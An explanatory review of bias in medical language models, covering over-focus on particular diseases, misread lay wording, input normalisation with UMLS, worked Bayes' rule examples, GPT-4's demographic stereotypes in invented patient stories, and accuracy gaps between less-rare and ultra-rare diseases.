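# Bias in medical language models: over-focus on particular diseases, misread lay wording, and input normalisation

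## How a medical language model can misjudge a patient

A medical language model is a large language model that people use to answer health questions, suggest diagnoses or triage patients (decide how urgently each one needs care). It may be a general chatbot or a model tuned on medical text. Two kinds of error recur in its answers. In over-focus, the model gives a disease more weight than the patient's findings and the disease's real frequency justify. The model can also misread lay wording, the everyday words, idioms and style in which people without medical training describe symptoms. Developers often respond with input normalisation, which turns the patient's text into standard medical language before the model analyses it.

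Both faults are biases in the sense of systematic error. According to *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic mistakes, systematic errors are consistent or predictable, whereas random errors fall in no particular direction. In *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, Rao, Boutrous and colleagues (2026) trace systematic errors in language models to imbalances in training data, how people annotate that data, and model design. In their own review, they limit the term "bias" to differences between groups of patients. The wider meaning suits over-focus better, because a model that overrates one disease for everybody can do harm without any difference between groups.

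### From a patient's message to an answer

Suppose a patient types "I keep having funny turns", a British idiom for short spells of feeling faint or unwell. Software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get similar vectors. Attention, a mechanism that carries information between tokens, then adjusts each token's vector to its context. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* gives the example of "bank", which gets a different vector after "fisherman" than after "customer". "Turns" also needs to be interpreted in context, because it can mean changes of direction as well as spells of illness.

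After many layers of calculation, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These calculations involve more than word association. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model formed an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin", and when they replaced it with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". In a medical case, the model represented pre-eclampsia (a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy) alongside gallbladder and bile-duct disease before choosing which symptom to ask about. When the researchers suppressed pre-eclampsia, the model asked instead about loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. Giving a disease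 too much weight can therefore also affect what the model asks next. The evidence is narrow because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model from 2024, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* that training sets all of these internal weights, usually in two steps. Developers first train a foundation model to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set, such as people's ratings of its answers or a collection of medical writing. Neither step requires a table of base rates, which are how common diseases are in the patient's population before anyone considers a symptom. The training text does show how often a disease is written about and which findings are mentioned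 with it. These patterns can differ a good deal from what doctors see in the clinic, since few doctors write case reports about ordinary colds.

*Counting Clues* (2025) describes a program that ranks diagnoses by how often each one occurs together with the patient's findings in two large text collections of the kind that developers use to train language models. This program can match a language model at picking the most likely diagnosis, which shows how much of the task word statistics can cover, though it does not prove that language models count in the same way. *MoBayes* (2026) suggests that such statistics can work against rare diseases. In its tests on 49 diseases, a language model working alone as the doctor did much worse on the rarest third. The paper attributes this to diseases that are frequent in medical text receiving a disproportionate share of the probability.

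That explanation is plausible but hard to isolate. The less rare diseases also tend to be the famous ones, as *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) acknowledges for its own set of rare-disease cases. When the researchers compared only diseases mentioned about equally often in a text corpus, the gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases narrowed only from 0.159 to 0.151. Either a count of mentions is a poor measure of how well training covers a disease, or something besides coverage makes the rarest diseases difficult.

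The training text also affects how well the model interprets a patient's words. Tokenisers give frequent words fewer tokens, according to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, so a dialect word or a new brand name is more likely to be split into several. If a phrase seldom appears near medical content, the model also has little text from which to learn what symptom it describes.

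*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from inside the models. The researchers took 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, which professional coders had labelled with diagnosis codes, and found internal representations of 17 broad disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, in all 11 open models they tested. They then applied the same representations, without refitting, to questions written by patients. In one family of models, the representations kept between 45% and 86% of their above-chance ability to tell the groups apart. A score of 0.90 on hospital notes, for example, would fall to between 0.68 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wording is only one possible cause of the drop, because the researchers fitted the representations to hospital notes, and patients' questions also differ from those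 notes in length and content.

### Availability bias, anchoring and base-rate neglect

Psychologists described similar errors in doctors long before language models existed, and researchers now use the same names for the models' errors. The names describe the pattern of an error but not its cause, since a model has no memory of a recent patient to influence its judgment, as a doctor might.

*Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) defines availability bias in doctors as judging a diagnosis more or less likely according to how easily examples come to mind. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models, where the bias means favouring a diagnosis that the training data probably over-represent. In its example, a model with this bias diagnoses breast cancer in a young woman with a mobile breast lump,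 although fibroadenoma, which is benign, is far more common at her age.

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a patient's findings. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives breast screening as an example. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Someone who takes the 80% as the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer overestimates it more than tenfold.

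Anchoring means holding to an early or prominent piece of information despite later evidence against it. In medicine, the anchor may be a triage label or another clinician's first impression, according to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*. Diyasena and colleagues describe a patient with known epilepsy who collapses and whose heart tracing shows complete heart block. Anchoring on the epilepsy would lead to a diagnosis of seizure. The misleading cue is in the patient's record and already in standard language, so rewording the input would not remove it.

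A misleading cue can also come from the prompt. Schmidgall and colleagues tested six models of that period on 1,273 exam questions, adding a sentence to each question that pointed to a wrong answer. A remark that the model had recently given a similar patient this wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy by 12.9% on average, and a remark that doctors most often choose it reduced accuracy by 18.2%. A few words could easily shift these older models' answers, although over-focus from training can occur without such a sentence.

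A model is right to favour a common disease in proportion to its base rate. Amoretti and Lalumera argue that mental shortcuts can be reliable where they fit the environment. A model over-focuses when it favours a disease more than the base rate and the findings support.

### The two faults in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a base rate with a finding. The numbers below are invented, and the calculation is only an analogy, because a language model does not explicitly compute it when answering a patient.

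Suppose that every patient in a clinic has either disease A or disease B. A has a base rate of 0.9 and B of 0.1. A certain symptom occurs in 20% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B. For a patient with the symptom, the rule gives:

P(B | symptom) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

In a group of 1,000 patients, 180 with A and 80 with B have the symptom, so 80 of the 260 patients with the symptom have B. The symptom is strong evidence for B, but A is still more likely.

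Over-focus changes the model's starting probability for a disease. A model that reads the symptom correctly but starts with B at 0.4 ends with B at 0.73. Misread wording changes the evidence. If the model has the right base rates but mistakes the patient's phrase for a different symptom, one that occurs in 30% of patients with A and 10% of those with B, it ends with B at 0.04.

| Situation | Starting weight of B | Symptom in A | Symptom in B | Resulting probability of B |
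|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.1 | 20% | 80% | 0.31 |
| Over-focus only | 0.4 | 20% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Misread wording only | 0.1 | 30% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Both faults | 0.4 | 30% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Both faults, then normalisation | 0.4 | 20% | 80% | 0.73 |

Perfect normalisation replaces the misread symptom with the true one. If misreading is the model's only fault, this moves its answer from 0.04 to the correct 0.31. Normalisation changes nothing if the only fault is over-focus, because the model was already reading the words correctly. With both faults, the model starts at 0.18, which is too low but still ranks A first. Correcting only the wording then raises the answer to 0.73, which is further from the truth and ranks B first.

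This happened because the two errors had partly offset each other. Over-focus multiplied the odds of B by six and the misreading divided them by twelve, so together they only halved the odds. Normalisation corrected the misreading but not the over-focus, which left the odds at six times what they should have been. A team that looked only at final answers might wrongly conclude that the normaliser had garbled the message.

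The outcome depends on the direction of each error. If the model had underrated B, with a starting weight of 0.02, both faults would have lowered the answer to about 0.01. Normalisation would then have raised it to 0.08, still far below 0.31.

Real models fit this scheme loosely, because they assign probabilities to words and not to diseases. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction on the records of 660 hospital patients in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*. They asked two open models whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. Probabilities taken from the models' answer tokens always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and separated sick from healthy patients no better than chance. Percentages the models stated in words did hardly better. Both models had modest abilities even for their time, so these results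 are a poor guide to current systems.

Newer models handle the arithmetic far better. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models update their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate the rule when they answer without step-by-step reasoning, but that modern reasoning models compute the correct result exactly in an invented world of protein classes. The researchers supplied the starting probabilities in that experiment, whereas a patient's message rarely includes any. Correct arithmetic also does not fix a wrong starting probability, so the model that starts with B at 0.4 still reaches 0.73 when it applies the rule perfectly.

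### Normalisation, UMLS and MedQA

Input normalisation takes three main forms. Synonym mapping replaces a listed word or phrase with its standard equivalent, such as a drug's brand name with its generic name. Concept normalisation links a phrase to one coded entry in a medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" receive the same code. Rewriting restates the patient's whole account in clinical language, often using another language model.

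Much of this work relies on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains. Its largest part is a thesaurus that NLM organises by meaning and builds from many vocabularies for patient care, billing, statistics and research, according to NLM's *About the UMLS*. Names that mean the same thing share a single code, the Concept Unique Identifier, which lets software move from one vocabulary to another, as NLM's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial* explains. The May 2026 edition holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). The UMLS contains no base rates for a particular patient's population, so linking a patient's words to the correct concept identifies what the patient described but not how likely each disease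 is.

Researchers often measure the effect of wording with MedQA, a set of questions from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) describe how they collected it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set, and each has four options with one right answer. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others present a vignette, a short written patient case, and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next examination. In one vignette, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days, "denies gross hematuria" (visible blood in the urine) and has a negative urine culture, and the right answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*.

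The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of MedQA's English test questions correctly. Schmidgall and colleagues note that the best published result had reached 90.2% by 2024. But MedQA cases use clinical terms, such as "gross hematuria", that few patients would use, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would understand a patient's own account. Researchers can test that by rewording a case while keeping its facts and correct answer the same. MedQA is less suited to measuring over-focus on particular diseases, because exam writers choose cases to test knowledge, and the mix of diseases may not match that of any real population.

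## Disease stereotypes in GPT-4's patient stories

Researchers can test for over-focus without exam questions by naming a disease, asking the model many times to invent a patient who has it, and looking at what kind of patient it tends to invent. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*.

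A model may get a disease's overall frequency roughly right but overestimate how common it is in one group of people and underestimate it in others. Invented patients can reveal this error, which an overall count of diagnoses would miss.

### A thousand stories per disease

The researchers wrote ten prompts with a blank for the disease. AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT perpetuates racial and gender biases*, a report on a radiology news site, quotes two of them. One begins "Compose a brief presentation of a patient presenting with [CONDITION]" and asks for demographic information and medical history. In the other, the user is a medical educator who wants a short case. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, where several of the researchers work, the team ran each prompt 100 times per disease, which gave 1,000 stories for each. The 18 conditions included common ones, such as high blood pressure and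 type 2 diabetes, and less common ones, such as lupus and multiple sclerosis. The team compared the race and gender of the invented patients with published estimates for real patients in the United States.

The best-known result concerns sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflammatory cells form in the lungs and other organs. AuntMinnie reports that of the 1,000 stories, 966 described a Black patient, 835 a female patient and 810 a Black woman. Hispanic and Asian patients generally appeared too rarely, except in stories about hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they appeared too often.

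Gender showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 made 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients women, compared with about 66% in reality, according to a follow-up paper by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. A later study uses 74% as the real figure, which is still well below GPT-4's 97%.

### True differences and exaggerated ones

Some of this skew reflects real differences in who gets each disease. Zack and his co-authors accept that women and people of African ancestry have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *GPT-4 Carries Risk of Re-Enforcing Bias, Stereotypes, Study Finds* (2024). A model that gave every group an equal share of the stories would therefore also be wrong. Comparing a group's share of the stories with its share of real patients shows whether the model exaggerates a real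 difference.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give figures for sarcoidosis in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 produced 966 Black patients in 1,000 stories, but in their benchmark, 33.2% of US patients with the disease are Black. A model that drew patients at random from the real population would produce about 332, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 30.

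The gap looks larger still when converted into risk. Black people make up about 12% of the US population, so the rate of sarcoidosis among them, relative to the rate among everyone else, is:

(33.2 / 66.8) / (12 / 88) = 3.6

If GPT-4's stories were an accurate sample of patients, the same calculation would give:

(96.6 / 3.4) / (12 / 88) = 208

GPT-4's stories imply that the risk of sarcoidosis is about 200 times as high in Black patients, when it is actually three to four times as high. If a model applied that association in diagnosis, it would suggest sarcoidosis too readily in Black patients and hardly at all in anyone else.

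Much of the gender skew could arise because the prompt asked for an example, not a random sample. A model that knew the epidemiology perfectly but always chose the most common kind of patient would make every rheumatoid arthritis patient a woman. Choosing the most common kind of patient can't explain the racial skew in sarcoidosis, because White patients are the largest group in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, at 57.9% of US patients. GPT-4 seems to have chosen a group known for its raised risk, even though that group makes up only a third of patients.

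*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) points out that real disease distributions overlap heavily between the sexes, so a system that followed true base rates would remain uncertain about individual cases. Picking the same sex almost every time is therefore a warning sign, even when the model favours the right group.

Huang and colleagues also applied the test to seven open models. They asked each one for 1,000 synthetic health records for each of 20 diseases, 140,000 in all, and subtracted a group's real share from its share of the records. Their results for Black patients with sarcoidosis vary widely:

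| Model | Black patients in the records | Difference from 33.2% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 13.0% | −20.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 34.7% | +1.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 92.6% | +59.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 88.2% | +55.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.9% | +20.7 |
| Yi-6B | 11.9% | −21.3 |
| Yi-34B | 88.2% | +55.0 |

The numbers in the model names give their size in billions of parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models write more complete records but have stronger biases. For high blood pressure, which affects men and women almost equally, the share of male patients rose from 46.8% in the smallest Qwen model to 97.3% in the largest. The sarcoidosis figures fit Huang and colleagues' conclusion for Qwen and Yi but not for Llama 2. The researchers acknowledge that the trend for gender was not statistically significant. The smallest models often left race out of the record, which lowers the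 share of every racial group.

### Changing only the patient's race or gender

GPT-4 wrote the stories from a given disease, but diagnosis starts from the patient, so Zack and colleagues tested it separately. They used 19 cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching tool for medical trainees, choosing ones in which the list of likely diagnoses should be similar whatever the patient's race or gender. They then changed only the race and gender and asked GPT-4 to list the ten most likely diagnoses in order.

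Changing the patient's gender or race significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in 37% of the cases, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. In a case of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), the model ranked panic or anxiety as more likely for women than for men. It also ranked HIV and syphilis higher for patients from racial minorities than for White patients. The researchers found this troubling "even if some of these associations might be reflected in societal prevalence", Managed Healthcare Executive reports. Differences in how common these conditions are across groups could justify some change in rank, but the change alone doesn't show how much.

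Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, repeated the experiment on real hospital notes with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They made a male and a female version of the notes of each of 50 heart and circulation patients, and asked the model for ten diagnoses 100 times per version. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 50 cases, and was worse for women in eight and better in three. The largest gap was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, which the model ranked lower for the woman (9.1 on average) than for the man (6.2). Most gaps were much smaller. For coronary artery disease, the average ranks were 3.03 for the man and 3.06 for the woman.

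In four of the 11 cases, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman, as GPT-4 had done. But two of the three cases in which it did better for women were of pulmonary embolism, where Zack and colleagues had found that GPT-4 favoured panic in women. The direction of the bias in one case therefore doesn't reliably predict its direction in another, even for the same disease.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Clinical Doctors?*, measured over-focus more directly. They gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and the Chinese model Qwen1.5-72B 336,920 hospital records, each with a known diagnosis, and asked them to choose from 193 diseases. For each disease, they compared the number of patients the model diagnosed with the number who had it. The records contained 600 heart attacks in men and 600 in women, but the researchers report 680 predicted cases for men and 340 for women.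 GPT-4 diagnosed torn knee cartilage in 440 men and 460 women, while the records contained 280 men and 600 women with the injury.

Because the true number of cases is known, real differences in frequency cannot explain these gaps, but differences in symptoms might. Heart attacks can present differently in women, so a model that relied on typical male symptoms would miss some women's heart attacks even without being given the patient's sex. Krieger and colleagues rule this out by keeping every symptom the same, but their study covers only 50 patients from one hospital.

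Any such comparison must also allow for noise, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical system that changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. If changing a patient's race altered 8% of that system's answers, this would not be evidence of bias. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on rating patients' pain and deciding on opioid treatment. To allow for noise, they matched each patient with a White man who had the same case and the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

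This is good evidence against a large racial or sex bias in how these models rate pain, though the results on opioids are less precise. It has little bearing on disease stereotypes, because the task did not require a diagnosis.

### Disease names and demographic terms in training text

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so outsiders cannot directly check where its associations came from. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) instead studied Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on The Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of English text.

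The researchers compiled keywords for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. A program then counted how often a disease keyword appeared in the text near a group keyword, within windows of 50 to 250 tokens. These counts gave a ranking of the groups for each disease.

They obtained a second ranking from the models. They put each disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", and calculated how strongly the model favoured each version. A third ranking came from official US health survey data, which were available for only 15 of the diseases. To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

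tau = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Five groups form ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on the order of six pairs and disagree on four, tau is 0.2.

The models' rankings had a tau near zero with real prevalence, regardless of model size. They usually matched the counts from The Pile better, especially for gender, although the top-ranked racial group often differed between the model and the text. The team also tested widely used open models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, and none of their rankings had a tau above 0.35 with real prevalence. The median was −0.05.

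Part of the mismatch may come from how it is measured. The survey data give the rate of a disease within each group, and Indigenous people often have the highest rate. But they make up under 1% of the US population, so for almost any disease it would be false to say that patients are "usually" Indigenous. A model could therefore be right about which group most patients belong to and still score badly. This weakens the claim that the models contain no information about real prevalence, but not the finding that their associations partly follow the text.

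Chen and colleagues also compared versions of the largest Llama 2 model to examine the effects of alignment, which is further training to make a model follow instructions and human preferences. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, barely changed the order of racial groups. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and extra training on medical text changed it more, but neither brought it closer to reality. In English, all the aligned versions shifted towards women over men and away from Black patients. Such a shift might reduce one stereotype, but it would also weaken the association for diseases where it is correct.

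The results also varied with the language of the sentence. Llama 2 and Mistral favoured Black patients in English and Spanish, and White patients in Chinese and French. Disease prevalence in America does not depend on the language used to describe it, so these differences must come from the models.

In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) did a similar count for the 18 diseases in Zack and colleagues' study. They used RedPajama, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens built to resemble the training data of Meta's first Llama model. In the main analysis, they counted race and gender terms within 50 words of a disease term. Only 8.2% of disease mentions had a race term that close. Among those race terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who are 12% of the population, and 37.7% to White people, who are 58%.

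The researchers suggest two reasons for the imbalance. Writers often treat White as the default and mention race only when a patient is not White. "Black" can also mean the colour, which would inflate its count.

The text can explain only part of GPT-4's behaviour. Black people were over-represented in the text for every disease except hepatitis B, but GPT-4 over-represented them even more, most of all for high blood pressure, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were under-represented in the text but over-represented in GPT-4's stories. Hansen and colleagues think models may learn strong associations from a small part of the text, or indirectly, for example by connecting a group with poverty and poverty with illness. Counting nearby words would not detect these indirect associations.

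How often a text mentions a disease is a separate issue, more relevant to rare diseases than to stereotypes about who gets a disease.

### Newer models and corrective prompts

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, reran the story test on two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of the 18 conditions, making 36,000 across both models. This time the prompts specified a US population. The researchers counted a condition as misrepresented if a group's share was more than 20 percentage points from the real figure.

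| Model | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by gender | Median excess of Black patients (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 |

The GPT-4 figures come from Zack and colleagues' published data rather than a new run, so small differences between the rows mean little, but it is fairly safe to conclude that the reasoning models were no better overall. Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The model often wrote that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group before choosing the patient, but it cited no figures. That would produce the pattern seen in sarcoidosis, where a group at higher risk makes up nearly all the patients. Twenty traces are too few to settle the matter, and a model's written reasoning does not always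 reflect how it reached its answer.

Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, told GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 to follow the real distribution of patients and avoid stereotypes. The generated patients still differed significantly from real ones for all ten diseases and all five models. The instruction is hard to follow because a model that writes one story at a time has no access to the others, so it would have to pick each patient's race at random with the right odds. Docking and colleagues suggest showing the model its earlier cases, which would at least let it detect when one group keeps recurring.

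In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried a simpler instruction on Google's small Gemma-2 models, adding one sentence against stereotypes. For three conditions that the models strongly associated with Black patients, this lowered the share of Black patients from 88% to 64% (cocaine abuse), from 85% to 71% (high blood pressure in pregnancy) and from 99% to 84% (uterine fibroids). The researchers then switched off an internal feature that responded to mentions of Black identity, which lowered the shares further, to 46%, 52% and 73% respectively. Switching off the feature worked less well when the model had to assess real patient notes.

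The results on diagnosis are more encouraging. Xing and Gouliev also gave the five models ten of the NEJM Healer cases and changed only the patient's race. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences in how they ranked the experts' top diagnoses, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed two, Llama 3.3 four and Grok 3 eight. With only ten runs for each version of a case, the test could easily miss small effects. Still, GPT-4.1 failed the story test for every disease but showed no significant bias in the diagnosis test, so a model that writes skewed stories will not necessarily be biased in its diagnoses.

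Skewed stories can themselves do harm when people use them to teach students or create artificial patient data. The skew is hard to spot in individual cases. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) asked four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, to answer a depression questionnaire as 120 different kinds of people. Individual answers looked credible, but 18.2% of the simulated people reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

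These studies tested only models that are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so they do not measure how strong the stereotypes are in those leading models.

### Why replacing lay terms does not help

Input normalisation would have no lay words to change in the story tests, because the prompt already contains the disease's standard name. A synonym list would leave "sarcoidosis" as it is, and its UMLS code would carry no information about who gets the disease. Chen and colleagues took their disease keywords largely from standard medical vocabularies, so the associations they counted in the training text are with the standard names.

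Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues traced one such association inside OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model that made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients women. They found that the model represents the patient's gender as it processes the disease name, in its middle layers at the name's last token, which for multiple sclerosis is part of the word "sclerosis". When they replaced the activity there with a strengthened copy of the activity for the word "male", every patient in the new stories was a man and the rest of the text hardly changed.

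The same limit applies to diagnosis. Suppose a Black woman writes that she is short of breath and has tender red lumps on her shins. A normaliser could change this to "dyspnoea" and "erythema nodosum", a skin condition that can be a sign of sarcoidosis. That may help the model recognise her symptoms. But the normaliser would leave "Black woman" unchanged because it is already standard English, so any exaggerated association the model makes between Black women and sarcoidosis would remain. If a White man with sarcoidosis described the same symptoms, the normaliser would produce the same terms, but the model might still overlook his disease.

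Deleting race and gender from the message would be a different operation, with its own drawbacks. Hansen and colleagues stress that some associations are medically useful, and a model not given a patient's sex could not use it to rule out prostate cancer or pre-eclampsia. Deletion may also fail to remove information about race. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes that Ahsan and Wallace studied mentioned race, yet a single internal feature of the larger Gemma-2 model could distinguish Black from White patients with a score of 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5.

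## Well-known and rare diseases in diagnosis tests

A model may misjudge who gets a disease, and it may also favour well-known diseases over obscure ones in every kind of patient. *One Score, Two Decisions* looks for this second bias by comparing models' accuracy in diagnosing rare diseases with their accuracy in diagnosing extremely rare ones.

### Accuracy on less-rare and ultra-rare diseases

The cases come from the Phenopacket Store, a collection of 10,374 real patient records. Each record gives a confirmed diagnosis and lists the patient's findings in terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of about 18,000 abnormalities such as seizures or short stature. The models received only these terms and had to list the five most likely diseases in order. Misread lay wording cannot explain their errors, because the input used standard terms.

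The researchers grouped the diseases using Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. "Ultra-rare" diseases affect fewer than 10 people per million, and "less-rare" ones affect 10 or more. More than half of the 780 diseases have no documented prevalence and form a third group. The models did almost as badly on this group as on ultra-rare diseases. Counting these diseases as less-rare would have cut accuracy on the less-rare group from about 40% to 19% and hidden much of the difference between the less-rare and ultra-rare groups.

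The table shows how often selected systems put the right disease first in a sample of 2,000 cases.

| System | Less-rare | Ultra-rare | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 8.6-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% | 25-fold |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% | 6-fold |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 2.6-fold |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 2.2-fold |
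| Findings-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% | 1.2-fold |

Accuracy fell by a factor of between 8.6 and 25.1 across the eight small open models in the study. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far larger model, did no better than Llama or Mistral on less-rare diseases but was several times as accurate on ultra-rare ones. Greater scale therefore seems to help most with ultra-rare diseases, where the small models are weakest. The study did not include the leading closed models.

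The program in the last row, which is not a language model, compares the patient's findings with a published profile of each disease and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. It ignores how common or well known a disease is, and its accuracy hardly fell. This suggests that the findings are often enough to identify an ultra-rare disease.

However, many of the profiles draw on the same publications as the patient records. The figures in the table exclude findings that only the patient's own publication supports. When the researchers also excluded findings that both this publication and others support, the program's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases dropped to 5.2%, about the same as that of the best small models. They consider the first check too lenient and the second too strict, so the program's real accuracy probably lies in between.

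Letting a model answer only when it is confident would not solve the problem for the small models. Suppose a model puts the right disease first for 46 of 1,000 ultra-rare patients, as Llama did. If it answers only for the 100 patients it is most confident about, at most 46 of those answers can be right, even if the 100 include every patient it diagnosed correctly. In general, if a model is right in a fraction p of all cases and answers only a fraction c of them, at most p/c of its answers can be right.

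A low score on ultra-rare diseases does not by itself prove over-focus. Before symptoms are considered, a disease that affects 50 people per million is 50 times as likely as one that affects one person per million, so ranking the more common disease first may be correct in an ordinary clinic. The Phenopacket Store has about four ultra-rare cases for every less-rare one, so a model that followed real base rates would lose marks on it. The scores also don't show which diseases the models named instead of the correct ones.

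### Averaging by case and by disease

The fall of 8.6-fold to 25.1-fold gives every patient equal weight. But in the full collection, the 1,167 patients with less-rare diseases share only 81 diagnoses, and 405 of these patients have neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic condition that causes tumours on nerves. A model that recognises this disease will score well on the whole group.

A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether it is averaged over patients or over diseases. As an invented example, suppose a model is tested on 40 patients with one well-known disease and 10 patients with each of six obscure ones. It correctly diagnoses 36 of the 40 and one in each group of 10. Its accuracy is 42% averaged over patients but about 21% averaged over diseases, because it scores 90% on one disease and 10% on each of the other six. If it scores 4% on ultra-rare diseases by either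 method, its accuracy falls more than tenfold when averaged over patients but only about fivefold when averaged over diseases.

The real results changed in the same way. Giving each disease equal weight lowered the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases from about 40% to about 10%. Accuracy on ultra-rare diseases changed little, because no single disease dominates that group. The drop in accuracy from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases shrank to between 1.9-fold and 6.1-fold.

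Averaging by disease is the better guide to how a model treats rare diseases in general. The number of patients per disease in the Phenopacket Store depends on what researchers publish and which publications its curators include, so it doesn't match what a clinic would see. Both methods show a gap between the two groups, but a few famous diseases strongly influence the most striking figures.

### Rarity and fame in the training text

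Less-rare diseases also tend to be more famous, so the fall could be due to rarity, fame or both. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare enough famous ultra-rare diseases with enough obscure less-rare ones. Some diseases fit these descriptions, such as progeria, which makes children seem to age rapidly and is far better known than most diseases that are as rare.

The researchers could not measure how often each disease appears in the models' training text, so they used the number of cases each disease has in the Phenopacket Store as a substitute. Comparing diseases that were equally well covered by this measure barely narrowed the gap in accuracy. They also paired each less-rare disease with the ultra-rare disease closest to it in number of cases, and the gap was 0.169, slightly larger than the original 0.159. But there were only 13 pairs, and a disease can be well known without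 having many cases in the collection.

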